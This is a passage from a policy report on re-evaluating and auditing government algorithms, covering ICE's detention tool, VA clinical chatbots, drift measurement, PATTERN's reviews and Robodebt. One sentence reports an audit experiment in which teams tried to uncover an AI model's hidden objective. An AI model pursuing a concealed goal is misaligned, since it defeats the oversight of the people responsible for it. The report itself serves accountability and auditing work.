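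Validation would have been difficult because ICE can see who absconds only among the people it releases, a problem known as selective labels. Koulish and Evans suggested using the COVID-19 pandemic as a natural experiment. The number of people in detention fell from more than 50,000 a day to under 15,000 during the pandemic, so ICE could have checked how many of the people it would normally have held went on to flee or commit crimes.

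Koulish and Evans conclude that ICE used detention to punish and deter. Their data show that risk ratings came to have little bearing on the outcome, but it is harder to establish motive from such records. An elected government is entitled to change detention policy, and the 2017 order was public. But once the tool could no longer recommend release for even the lowest-risk person, it no longer served the purpose ICE had introduced it for. ICE should have either approved it again for a new stated purpose or stopped using its recommendations.

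Outsiders learned of the changes slowly. In 2018, Reuters reported that the tool had lost its release option. ICE said at the time that the tool could "still make recommendations on bond eligibility", according to Vice. The NYCLU, a civil liberties group, requested records in July 2018 and later sued ICE. The data it obtained showed that the bond option had been removed in 2015, The Intercept reported in 2020. ICE may have meant something narrower in 2018, but case data are better evidence of what the tool recommended than a spokesman's statement.

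Evans and Koulish also had to sue for records. Their paper *Manipulating Risk* (2020) was the first to publish the tool's method, eight years after the tool's launch. Because they had the scoring rules as well as the case data, they could connect changes in detention to particular changes in the algorithm. Someone requesting records about a similar system should ask for both the rules and the data.

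M-25-21 would probably not have required a reassessment. Removing the release recommendation looks like a significant modification, but the memorandum does not cover rule-based systems.

It is unclear whether ICE still uses the tool, which DHS was considering whether to keep in 2021. The department still has broad legal discretion to release people who are not subject to mandatory detention, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Non-Detained Docket (NDD)*. But a risk rating has little effect on release where detention is mandatory, and the second Trump administration has argued that mandatory detention covers many more immigrants, including some who have lived in the country for years. One federal appeals court accepted that policy in February 2026 (Gomez Bohorquez 2026, *Trump's Radical Mandatory Immigration Detention Policy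 Upheld by US Appeals Court*), and another rejected it in April (Montoya-Galvez 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump administration's mandatory ICE detention policy*).

### Chat tools with no single purpose

Researchers could compare the detention tool's later use with its original function, but a general-purpose chat tool has no such function because staff can ask it to do almost anything with text. The Department of Veterans Affairs provides two chat tools that staff may use with patient information: VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat.

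In January 2026, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* warned of a potential risk to patients because staff could use a chatbot's output to support medical decisions and copy it into health records, even though the output might be wrong or incomplete. The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs VA's hospitals and clinics, had no formal way to identify, track or resolve such risks. The officials who introduced the tools for clinical use had not coordinated with VA's patient safety centre. Task & Purpose, a military news site, noted that the review cited no specific case in which a patient had been at risk.

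The full review, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June. Inspectors examined 135 prompts that staff had shared in an internal app and classed 79 (59%) as clinical. Of these, 56 were for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarising and six for other purposes. Employees chose which prompts to share, so the clinical share of all use may not match this figure. The department has no way to measure it.

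The department had classed another tool, Ambient AI Scribe, as high-impact. It listens to appointments and drafts notes for the medical record, and many of the shared prompts are for much the same task. But the department did not class the chat tools as high-impact, and its AI leaders compared them to a search engine. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, whereas a chatbot writes new text. Their objection seems right. A chatbot that is low-risk when it rewords a memo can be high-impact when it summarises symptoms for a doctor.

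The inspectors also searched a system that receives about 180,000 patient safety reports a year and found no mention of AI. This is poor evidence of safety, because the reporting form had no category for AI and nothing in a patient's record shows that a chatbot wrote part of it. Someone reporting a wrong dose would probably file it as a medication error.

The review cites a study of AI-written clinical documentation that found a 1.5% rate of invented content and a 3.5% rate of omissions. The researchers considered 44% of the inventions and 17% of the omissions major, so major errors of the two kinds were about equally common, at roughly 0.7% and 0.6%. The omissions may be more dangerous because nothing on the page looks wrong. Error rates for the department's own tools could be higher or lower, depending partly on the prompts.

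Neither tool could search the web during the inspectors' review, but VHA later reported that Copilot Chat could. Any earlier test of its answers to medical questions would now be out of date.

VHA agreed with two of the three recommendations and agreed "in principle" with the one to define permitted clinical uses. It promised rules for clinical use, testing before deployment, ongoing monitoring and penalties for misuse, and work has begun on adding AI to the safety reporting system. The target date for all three is April 2027, 15 months after the first warning. An official defended the light oversight by saying the guidance was to push risk management "down to the lowest reasonable level". This approach fits M-25-21's call to remove bureaucratic barriers, and a total ban might drive staff to chatbots outside the department's control. But individual doctors can't see a pattern of errors across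 hundreds of hospitals and clinics.

When a tool has no single purpose, an agency can approve individual tasks instead of the tool itself. Each task then has an intended function that a reviewer can check. A list for a hypothetical hospital might begin like this.

| Task | Permitted? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reword a letter that contains no personal data | Yes | The sender reads it first |
| Summarise a patient's record | Only with a tested prompt | A clinician compares it with the record and marks the note as AI-drafted |
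| Suggest a diagnosis or dose | No | Staff use an approved medical tool |
| Rank patients for treatment | No | The hospital would have to assess this as a separate system |

The inspectors themselves, for example, used Copilot Chat for a defined task, reviewing interview transcripts and documents. Colleagues had reviewed and evaluated the prompts, and the inspectors checked the output against the originals.

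A reviewer can check whether staff keep to the list by classifying a random sample of real conversations by task. Suppose staff hold 50,000 conversations a month and the reviewer reads 400. If 24 fall outside the list, the estimate is 6%, or 3,000 conversations a month, with a plausible range of roughly 4% to 9%. For some of the clinical conversations, the reviewer should then check the patients' records to see what staff copied and whether it was correct. This is much easier if AI-drafted notes are marked. The sample will contain intimate details, so it needs the same access controls as the medical records. If many staff use the tool for the same unlisted task, they probably need help with it, and the agency should either test and approve that use or provide something better.

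### Measuring drift

The people a system handles can also change without anyone giving it a new task. GAO's framework uses "data drift" for changes in the inputs and "model drift" for changes in how the inputs relate to the predictions. An agency should decide in advance how much of each it will accept, based on the risk, and may have to retrain a model that exceeds those limits. How often to check depends on how quickly the cases change. For example, a model that detects phishing emails needs more frequent checks than one that recognizes ordinary objects in photographs, because criminals change their methods to avoid detection.

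One test for data drift is the population stability index. The reviewer divides cases into categories and compares each category's share now with its share at approval:

index = sum over all categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that when the agency approved a system, 80% of claimants were employees and 20% were self-employed, and that the split is now 60/40.

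| Category | Old share | New share | Difference | ln(new/old) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.20 | −0.288 | 0.058 |
| Self-employed | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0.139 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.196 |

The index is about 0.20. It is zero when nothing has changed. A fall in one category can't cancel a rise in another, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. Analysts often treat a value under 0.1 as small and one over 0.25 as large, but these are conventions, and the agency still has to find out whether the change affects its decisions.

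The result depends heavily on the baseline. If the split moves from 80/20 to 60/40 in ten monthly steps of two points each, comparing each month with the previous one gives about 0.002 each time, which is too small to cause concern. Comparing the last month with the approved population gives 0.20.

The index is also unreliable for small samples and new categories. With ten categories and only 100 recent cases, it averages about 0.09 even if the population has not changed. If a category had no cases at approval, the formula would divide by zero. Analysts often substitute a tiny share for the zero, but the result depends on the share they choose. For a new group that now makes up 5% of cases, an assumed share at approval of 0.1% adds about 0.19 to the index, while 0.01% adds about 0.31. It is better to report new categories separately.

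A small group's share can change a lot without affecting the index much. If people over 65 go from 0.1% of claimants to 0.5%, their share has grown fivefold, but this adds only about 0.006 to the index.

Other changes leave the index at zero. If parliament raises the savings limit for a benefit, claimants' savings may stay the same, but a system that still applies the old limit will wrongly refuse some of them. The way traits combine can also change. Suppose half of claimants are under 30 and half rent their homes. If all the renters are under 30 at first and all are 30 or over later, the shares for age and renting stay the same, but the system is dealing with different households.

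The index also cannot detect a fault that has existed since launch, such as the missing savings in Australia's pension software. Nor does it detect when a second team starts to use an old score, because the inputs and scores stay the same. Applying the index to outputs as well as inputs would help detect some changes. For example, the detention tool's share of release recommendations fell to zero, which a monthly count would have revealed.

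### Extending a system that works

Agencies have good reasons to give a successful system more work. It has a history of real decisions, including known errors, which a new system lacks. Building a second one costs money and may repeat mistakes the first team already fixed. Delay also hurts the public if claimants wait months for a decision that existing software could help staff make in a week. INTOSAI Journal's *GAO Publishes Groundbreaking Framework for AI Accountability* lists moving systems "from one application space to another" among the issues that GAO's framework covers, so auditors should expect agencies to do it.

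A system's accuracy in one job may be weak evidence of how well it will do another. Suppose a council's model flags 1,000 households as likely to fall behind on rent, and 300 of them do. If the council phones all 1,000 to offer advice, the other 700 get a call they didn't need. If its fraud team investigates the same list, those 700 households face an investigation because of a wrong prediction about rent. The other 300 face one because they are short of money, which isn't evidence of fraud.

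An extension is a fresh approval, and not function creep, if the agency does the following before the new use begins.

1. It writes a new, testable statement of purpose.
2. It re-decides a random sample of the new cases and compares the results with the system's outputs.
3. It chooses a new cut-off that reflects what a mistake would cost the people affected.
4. Somebody outside both the project and the team that wants the output reviews the evidence, and a named official accepts the risk.
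5. It updates the public register and the notices that people receive.
6. It sets a date for the first review and names a person who can stop the new use.

Writing the new statement may be the most useful step, even when the agency clearly has the legal power to make the change. If ICE had written one in 2017, it would have had to state that a tool meant to limit detention would no longer recommend release for anyone, and a reviewer could have asked what purpose the risk ratings still served.

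The amount of work should depend on how much the new use differs from the original and how serious its consequences are. If a second office handles the same benefit under the same law for similar people, most of the original evidence still applies, and checking a sample of 300 cases might take a few weeks. Using the system for a new kind of decision with more serious consequences requires nearly as much evidence as launching a new system. If the new use has already begun, the agency should pause it where it can do so safely, carry out the same steps, and decide a sample of the affected cases again.

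## Scheduling re-evaluation and choosing reviewers

A sensible timetable has small monthly samples, a full re-evaluation every year, and extra reviews when something important changes. Re-deciding a few cases each month will reveal many faults that could otherwise go unnoticed for months until the annual review. The full re-evaluation is still necessary because an agency that only re-decides cases may never ask whether it should keep the system at all.

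### How often to sample

Suppose a software update introduces a defect that affects 2% of cases, and a reviewer who re-decides an affected case always notices it. The chance that a random sample of n cases contains at least one affected case is

chance of detection = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

| Plan | Cases re-decided in a year | Chance of catching at least one affected case |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cases a month | 600 | 64% in the first month, 87% within two, 95% within three |
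| 80 cases once a year | 80 | 80%, but only when the sample is drawn |
| 7 cases a month | 84 | 13% in the first month, 57% within six, 82% within a year |

The yearly sample is more likely to find the defect than any single month's sample of 50, and it takes about an eighth of the work of sampling every month. But if the defect appears the week after the sample, nobody will look for it for almost a year. In a system that makes 4,000 decisions a month, it would by then have affected about 960 people, compared with 160 after two months. An agency that can review only 80 cases a year should still spread them out, because it has about the same chance of finding the defect within the year and will usually find it earlier.

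A single wrong decision may not indicate a defect, however. If 1% of decisions are wrong for ordinary reasons, a sample of 50 will contain at least one such error about 39% of the time. Adding up the results over six months helps, because the 300 sampled cases would contain about three errors without the defect and about nine with it. An agency that starts an investigation when the six-month total reaches seven would catch the defect about 80% of the time and raise a false alarm about 3% of the time. Recording the cause of each error can reveal a defect even sooner. Two mistakes about the same clause of the same law deserve a closer look even if the total is normal. Even a sample of 600 cases a year can miss a very rare fault, so the agency should also search all its records for results that should be impossible.

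The yearly re-evaluation can reuse the monthly results. If 3% of 600 re-decided cases were wrong, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, which is precise enough for most error limits. The reviewers can then spend their time on questions that monthly samples don't cover: whether the specification still matches the law, whether errors fall more heavily on some groups, how often staff correct wrong outputs, and who else has started using the outputs. The review should end with a written decision, signed by a named official, to keep, change or stop the system.

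### Events that should bring a review forward

Some changes shouldn't wait for the next date in the calendar. The thresholds in this table are invented.

| Trigger | Threshold | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| New law | Any change to a rule that the system applies | Cases decided just before and just after the law took effect |
| System change | A new version, supplier model or cut-off | Old cases rerun on the new version, then 50 live cases from the first week |
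| Jump in appeals | Over 60 a month, when 40 is normal | Whether the appeals have a common cause |
| Breached error limit | A monthly sample above the limit in the statement of purpose | A larger sample, drawn at once |

A new law is the easiest trigger for re-evaluation to plan for, because the agency usually knows months ahead when the law takes effect. VA's software for burial claims applied outdated rules for about seven months after a law extended the benefit. If someone had re-decided a few dozen claims in the first week, they would probably have noticed the error.

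The threshold for appeals allows for random variation. If appeals arrive independently at an average of 40 a month, the monthly number typically varies by about six (the square root of 40), so 60 exceeds the average by more than three times the usual variation. The agency should also check whether appeals rose because it made more decisions that month.

A system can also exceed its error limit by chance. Three errors in 50 cases is a rate of 6%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 17%. Re-deciding another 200 cases would narrow that range considerably. If a wrong decision could leave someone without a home, the agency should have staff check every adverse decision while it waits for the result.

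Each trigger needs someone responsible for reporting it to the reviewers. Lawyers are likely to hear first about a new law, the appeals office about a rise in appeals, and the contract manager about a supplier's update, and they may not think to pass the news on.

### A prison risk score with a yearly review

The First Step Act, a US law of December 2018, requires the Justice Department to conduct an annual review of its system for assessing federal prisoners' risk and needs, validate the system statistically and publish the results. The risk part is the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs (PATTERN), a simple model learned from data on past prisoners. The National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the department's research agency, commissioned it. PATTERN gives each fact about a person a fixed number of points, and the total predicts whether the person will reoffend within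 three years of release.

PATTERN has separate scales for men and women. For each sex, one scale predicts "general recidivism" (any return to federal custody or any new arrest, except for most traffic offences), and the other predicts arrest for a violent offence. On the general scale for men, being under 26 adds 35 points, a long criminal history adds as many as 40, and completing 11 or more programmes subtracts 12. A total of 40 or more means medium or high risk.

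Consider a 25-year-old man with a short criminal history, an untreated drug problem, no school diploma and nothing else that affects his score. He gets 35 points for his age and eight for his record, and his total of 43 makes him medium risk. When he turns 26, his age counts for 28 points, and his new total of 36 makes him low risk. Completing two programmes would have had about the same effect.

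The rating affects how long people stay in prison. GAO's *Federal Prisons*, published in January 2026, explains that eligible prisoners earn ten days of credit for every 30 days in which they meet the conditions. People who stay at minimum or low risk over two consecutive assessments earn 15 days, or about 60 extra days a year. Prisoners can use credits to start supervised release sooner or to move sooner to home confinement or a halfway house. Those at medium or high risk must petition the warden before they can use theirs.

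The tool has changed several times since its release, partly because of the reviews.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | The Justice Department releases PATTERN, and public comment follows |
| January 2020 | The department publishes version 1.2, and the Federal Bureau of Prisons puts PATTERN into use |
| January 2021 | The first review reports errors in how the tool scored, coded and specified some facts. The bureau corrects the scoring typos |
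| December 2021 | The second review presents version 1.3, rebuilt with corrected data |
| April–May 2022 | The attorney general changes the cut-offs on the general scales, and version 1.3 goes into use |
| March 2023 | The third review tests version 1.3 on people released in fiscal year 2018 |
| August 2024 | The fourth review tests it on people released in fiscal year 2019 |

The first review is a good argument for a legal duty to re-evaluate, because reviewers who went through the original data and code found mistakes that remained after development, public comment and a year of use. But scheduling reviews does not guarantee that mistakes will be fixed promptly. The bureau went on using the old point values for more than a year after the review because the department wanted to consult experts and other interested parties before recalculating them.

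### What the PATTERN reviews measured

The reviews measure accuracy mainly by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss would give 0.5. The *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reported values from 0.75 to 0.79 for version 1.3. The fourth review, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), covered 40,293 people and found values from 0.745 to 0.776. PATTERN therefore gives the higher score to the person who reoffended in about three of every four such pairs, and its accuracy has been fairly steady.

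The fourth review also found that people whose risk level fell in prison reoffended less. Among men on the general scale, 35.5% of those whose level fell reoffended within three years, compared with 47.4% of those whose level stayed the same and 64.8% of those whose level rose. Changes in the score therefore help predict reoffending, but this does not show that the programmes caused the improvement, since people who complete them may already be more determined to stay out of prison.

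People with the same score reoffend at different rates depending on their racial group. Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men with the same score on the general scale, so the tool overstated their risk relative to white men. It also overstated the risk for Hispanic men by 4.3 points and for Asian men by 9.3, and understated the risk for Native American men by 12.5. It overstated the risk for Black women by 7.9 points, up from 6.9 in the previous review.

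These differences affect who gets the better rate of credit. Among men who did not reoffend within three years, 41% of Black men and 19% of white men had a medium or high general score. Part of that gap would remain even if a given score corresponded to the same risk for everyone, because the groups' reoffending rates differ. The overstatement is a separate fault, which NIJ calls its "leading concern" about the tool.

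The error has no simple correction because it runs in the opposite direction on the violent scale, where Black men are 4.9 points more likely to be arrested for a violent offence than white men with the same score. Lowering Black men's scores on both scales would reduce one error and increase the other. The department's new cut-offs in 2022 reduced the racial gap in risk levels, but cut-offs do not change how likely people with a given score are to be arrested.

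NIJ also hopes to measure reoffending by convictions instead of arrests. The Bureau of Prisons began working on this with the University of California, Berkeley in 2023, but in August 2024 NIJ did not know when the data would be ready. The choice of measure matters because, if police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, the general scale overstates their risk by even more than the reviews show.

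The First Step Act tells the department to reduce such disparities "to the greatest extent possible". Yearly reviews have kept the problem in public view but have not solved it. The differences were already present in the data used for the 2019 version, and the fourth review found that they had grown for Black men and women.

### Four reviews without a real decision

All four reviews tested PATTERN on people who had left prison before it came into use. Reviewers used old records to calculate what each person would have scored, then checked who had been arrested. This method tests the formula fairly, but it can't show whether staff enter the right facts, whether prisoners get their assessments on time, or whether knowing the score changes how prisoners and staff behave.

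The delay comes mostly from the three-year follow-up. According to the fourth review, the next one would cover releases from October 2019 to September 2020, including the first people the bureau had actually scored. But the pandemic changed early releases and policing in those months, so even those results would be hard to interpret.

A shorter follow-up would have let NIJ include people scored in practice in its reviews much sooner. In the fourth review, 27% of people had reoffended within one year and 44.8% within three, so about 60% of those who reoffended within three years did so in the first. NIJ could have kept the three-year measure for its main results and added a one-year test of people released more recently.

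GAO's audit of 57,902 people who entered prison between June 2022 and March 2024 provides some of the missing evidence about daily use. Staff completed about 75% of first risk assessments within the bureau's 28-day limit. They completed 99.6% of first reassessments within the legal limit of a year, but often missed the bureau's own shorter limits. Staff and union officials described cases in which staff pressed the button for a reassessment and the system recorded nothing. A late assessment can delay a prisoner's second low rating in a row, which is needed to earn an extra five days of credit a month.

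PATTERN's use in home confinement decisions needs separate evidence. The reviews counted returns to custody and arrests after release, but an official deciding whether to send someone home early needs to know how likely that person is to break the rules or offend while still serving the sentence. The two risks are probably related, though the fourth review does not test how closely.

The review dates have also slipped. The four reviews have consecutive years in their titles, from 2020 to 2023, but the gap between publications grew from 11 months to 15 and then 17. The fourth review appears to be the latest. GAO nevertheless concluded in January 2026 that the department had validated the system as the law requires.

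The Justice Department's own records could mislead an auditor about when a review is due. According to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*, the department's 2025 inventory lists PATTERN as high-impact, "agentic" AI in use since July 2025. The "agentic" label seems odd for a tool that adds up points, since it usually means software that plans and carries out tasks with some independence. The start date is also five and a half years later than the one in NIJ's review. An auditor who relied on the inventory's date would expect the first yearly review in mid-2026.

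### Who should do the review

A reviewer needs enough independence to report bad news, access to the evidence, and the expertise to understand it, and few people have all three.

| Reviewer | Independence | Access | Expertise | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating team | Low: it checks its own choices | Full and immediate | Knows the system well, but may share its designers' blind spots | Monitoring and monthly samples |
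| Separate unit in the agency | Moderate: it answers to the same head | Full, if the head insists | Law and casework, sometimes statistics | The yearly re-evaluation |
| Outside peer reviewers | Fairly high, but the agency picks them and may pay them | What the agency supplies | Chosen to suit the system | Technical and ethical questions |
| Inspector general | High | Usually a legal right to records | Auditing and the agency's programmes | Re-deciding real cases and following up |
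| National audit office | Very high | Usually a legal right to records | Auditing across government | Comparing agencies and finding missed reviews |
| Outside researchers | High, unless the agency funds them | Often only published or requested data | Deep but narrow | New methods and neglected questions |

PATTERN's reviewers fall between these rows. NIJ does not run prisons, but it belongs to the same department as the prison bureau and commissioned the tool. It hired two outside academics, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, as consultants for the reviews. *Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2023), which NIJ's library describes as the first "external validation" of PATTERN, therefore has two of the government's own consultants among its three authors. "External" in this sense normally means that the test used new data, not that the researchers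 were unconnected to the agency. The published reviews still include findings that embarrass the department, which is better evidence of independence than the reviewers' formal position.

In September 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) also announced a First Step Act Office that will report directly to its director, oversee time credits, monitor compliance and evaluate programmes. The announcement does not mention PATTERN, but the office could take on the checks that NIJ's reviews leave out, for example by recalculating a random sample of scores from prisoners' files. Because the office will also manage the credits, someone else should review that part of its work.

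Auditors are more independent, but an agency can't schedule their reviews. Inspectors general and audit offices choose most of their own subjects, and they will never audit many systems. They can compare agencies, as the Netherlands Court of Audit did in 2022 when it audited nine government algorithms, and they can check whether the internal reviews happened and were any good.

Outside researchers often lack access. Those who traced the changes to ICE's detention tool had to sue to get records. Access also mattered in an experiment where several teams tried to work out an AI model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the model's training data, and the one team without those samples failed.

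### Canada's rules for peer reviewers

The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains how to choose outside experts. A questionnaire places each federal system at one of four impact levels. Level 1 needs no peer review, levels 2 and 3 need at least one expert, and level 4 needs at least two, who must write at least two independent reports. Reviewers should normally have five years of relevant work experience, and the guide recommends a mix of technical and ethical expertise.

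The guide's advice on conflicts of interest would suit any kind of review. The department should choose outside reviewers who have had no part in the project. It should also be wary of reciprocal reviews, in which two departments assess each other's systems and both have a reason to be lenient. Payment can also create a conflict, so the guide suggests that fees be fair, documented and, where possible, paid to the reviewer's institution.

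The department still keeps a good deal of control, since it selects the reviewers and assembles the documents. If it gives a reason, such as security or privacy, it may publish a plain-language summary instead of the full report, which it writes in consultation with the reviewer. Reviewers get access to the model "where possible" and do not have to reproduce its outputs, so they could follow the guide without checking any results.

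The review happens before launch, so there are no live decisions to examine. The guide allows one to three months for it, and the department must publish the result before the system goes into production. The final report must state the date and the model version, so readers can at least tell when it is out of date.

The same arrangements could serve a review after launch with two additions. The experts, not the department, should draw a random sample of real cases. They should also read the first review and say whether its predictions were correct. For instance, if the original reviewers expected staff to catch most errors, the new reviewers could compare that prediction with the measured correction rate.

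For a system with serious consequences, the operating team could reasonably check the monthly sample, while a separate unit runs the yearly re-evaluation and outside experts take it over every third year. The outside experts could also re-decide 50 of the cases that the internal reviewers had passed. If they found five wrong, the agency would know that its own figures overstated the system's accuracy.

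### What gets in the way

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4). For the study, staff held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. One workshop had 33 participants from federal agencies, another had 26 outside specialists, and the third had 157 people. These add up to 216, although the study gives the total as over 250. Two reviewers sorted the comments into six categories of monitoring. The examples in the last column of the table are invented.

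| Category | What it covers | Example in a benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Re-deciding a sample of claims |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Counting claims lost in transfers between systems |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Measuring how often staff correct wrong outputs |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Looking for forged documents designed to fool the model |
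| Compliance | Laws, standards and guidelines | Checking letters against the notice rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Finding out whether refused families fall into debt |

Participants wanted standards that don't yet exist. One said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." This is partly because good measures depend on how a system is used, so a test for a translation tool is little help with a fraud model. Agencies may find this less of an obstacle than companies with general-purpose products do, because a benefit's rules already define a correct decision.

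Another common complaint was the lack of reliable answers to compare outputs with. Such answers can be late, expensive or unavailable. Re-decision provides them for many government systems but takes staff time. It works less well for a chatbot's summary of a long file, because two careful reviewers may disagree about what the summary should include.

Reviewers often lack the information they need. Suppliers may not tell agencies how a model works, or learn from them how staff use it. Logs can be scattered across several systems, and it may be illegal to share the personal data in them. Some employees also use AI tools on their own devices, which an agency's monitoring will not cover.

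Participants also said that monitoring is expensive, qualified staff are hard to hire, and teams have little to gain from reporting their own incidents. One participant described waiting months for permission to run field studies, by which time the technology may have changed. Asking users for feedback is cheaper, but most people ignore pop-up surveys, and those who reply tend to be unhappy.

Rao and colleagues don't recommend an interval, and they list how often to monitor and what should trigger a re-evaluation as open questions. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" For now, an agency has to choose its own interval, and it can at least base the choice on how many people a fault would harm before the next check.

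The study catalogues what specialists find difficult, with a focus on generative AI, so it can't show which obstacles do the most damage. Human factors came up more often in the workshops than in the papers, while security came up more often in the papers. This could mean researchers neglect how people use these systems, as the study suggests, or that the workshops attracted people who worry about human factors.

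### Expiry clauses

An expiry clause ends an agency's permission to use a system on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Under an ordinary review duty, an agency that misses the deadline can often keep using the system. For example, two of the tax agency's systems had no documented assessment, and nobody reported that they had stopped running. An expiry clause gives the people who want to keep a system a strong reason to finish the review on time.

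If reviewers don't finish on time and the system's approval lapses, the public bears the consequences. Suppose a system decides 1,000 claims a week and gets 3% wrong, while staff working without it get 5% wrong. If approval lapses for eight weeks, staff will make about 160 more errors than the system would have, and claimants will wait longer. But a hidden fault that affects 2% of claims would cause about 1,040 errors in a year. Counting errors alone, an eight-week lapse is worthwhile if the overdue review has more than about a 15% chance of finding such a fault and preventing a year of those errors.

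An expiry clause might harm the people a tool scores if the agency's review is late. If PATTERN's approval had lasted 12 months from each review, it would have lapsed for about three months before the third review and five months before the fourth. Prisoners waiting for a second low rating might then have missed the extra credit because the department was late. An expiry clause for a tool like this should name a fallback that doesn't penalise the people it scores, such as giving every eligible prisoner the higher rate until the review is finished.

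Agencies may also treat renewal as a formality. If 30 approvals expire on the same day, officials will be tempted to renew them without a proper review. It would help to stagger the dates, limit expiry to systems that can take away someone's money, liberty or home, and let an official outside the project grant one short extension, with published reasons.

A manual fallback also requires staff who know how to use it. Services Australia taught its staff little about calculating pensions by hand, so it could hardly have switched ISIS off at a month's notice. An agency in that position should practise the manual process on a few real cases each year, which would also give it an independent check on the software.

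Legislators sometimes set an end date for oversight of a system but not for the system itself. The First Step Act required the Justice Department to report to Congress every year on how the law was working. Some of the required information, including reoffending rates, depended on tracking people for years after release, and the department could not yet supply all of it. The reporting requirement expired in 2025, but PATTERN, the risk assessment tool developed under the law, stayed in use. GAO has asked Congress to consider extending the requirement.

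## Correcting the system and past decisions

An agency that confirms a fault must repair the software and undo what it has already done to people. This takes seven steps, and each needs someone with the authority to carry it out.

| Step | What the agency does | Who needs the authority | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Judge severity | Estimates how many people the fault affects and how badly, and checks whether the decisions are lawful | A reviewer with direct access to a senior official, and a lawyer from outside the project | The project team treats a legal fault as a technical one |
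| 2. Stop or limit | Halts new decisions of the affected kind and freezes the effects of old ones | A named official who can act the same day | The software stops, but debt collection continues |
| 3. Repair | Corrects the rule, model, data or procedure | The official in charge of the benefit, with rights over the supplier's code | The fix covers the reported cases and misses related ones |
| 4. Find everyone affected | Searches all past cases for the fault | Data staff with access to old records | The agency looks only at people who complained |
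| 5. Decide again | Reaches a fresh decision from the evidence | Qualified staff who did not make the first decision | Staff apply the same faulty rule |
| 6. Notify and repay | Explains the mistake, returns money and cancels penalties | The finance office, and whoever can recall debts from tax offices and employers | Letters go to old addresses |
| 7. Test the repair | Re-decides a sample of new and corrected cases | Somebody who did not build the repair | The agency closes the matter once it installs the fix |

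Severity depends on the harm to each person as well as the number of people. A fault that underpays 10,000 people by A$2 can probably wait for the next software release, but one that wrongly stops three families' rent money every week cannot. The legal check matters just as much, because getting most of the sums right doesn't help if a whole class of decisions has no legal basis. VBA closed the defect report on its survivors' benefits at this step, relying on a doubtful reading of the law.

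The process often fails between the second step and the sixth, because the official who can switch off the software seldom runs debt collection. A duty to stop using a system, like the American one for non-compliant high-impact AI, does not by itself freeze the debts the system has already created. The agency should freeze them before the repair, because it can resume collecting a genuine debt later, but someone who loses part of their wages to a false one may miss the rent in the meantime.

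Testing is the easiest step to skip, and Services Australia's first fix for its pension fault turned out to be incomplete. The same agency ran Robodebt, which went wrong at the first step and was not corrected for years.

### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a rule-based system that Australia used to claim back welfare payments. Since 2004, the welfare agency had compared the income people reported with their tax records. It found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. After pilots in 2015, the agency automated the work in 2016. By one estimate, the new system could send 20,000 debt notices a week, about the number of cases staff had investigated in a year.

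A person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave totals for longer periods. If the person did not supply fortnightly figures, the system spread the total evenly across the period. Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims a benefit for the other half, correctly reporting no income. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100.

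| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight while on the benefit | A$0 | A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$550 | A$550 − (0.5 × A$900) = A$100 |
| Apparent overpayment per fortnight | A$0 | A$450 |
| Debt for 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, and many people on benefits move in and out of work. A yearly total can be a good reason to ask someone about their income, but it does not prove a debt. Robodebt left people to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes for years so long ago that the tax office no longer expected them to have kept their payslips.

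Before the scheme began, officials received legal advice that it did not comply with the legislation. A government lawyer later told the royal commission that officials would leave unfavourable advice in draft.

In 2017 members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed benefit decisions, began to rule that averaged income could not prove a debt. Each ruling settled only one person's case. An appeal could have led to a ruling that applied more widely, but the department did not appeal, and it kept using its method for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish benefit rulings at that level, so other people with the same problem could not cite them.

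In April 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, recommended that the department reassess debts, write clearer letters, warn people that averaging could be less accurate, and evaluate the scheme before expanding it. These changes would have been sensible for a lawful scheme, but the debts were unlawful, and clearer letters could not fix that. An ombudsman also can only recommend changes. A Senate committee went further and called for the government to suspend the scheme, but the government extended it into 2021 in the 2018 budget to recover another A$373 million.

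That budget may help explain why the warnings had so little effect. The committee saw a conflict of interest because the department recovered more money when people found it harder to prove their real income. The officials judging how serious the fault was also had to meet a savings target.

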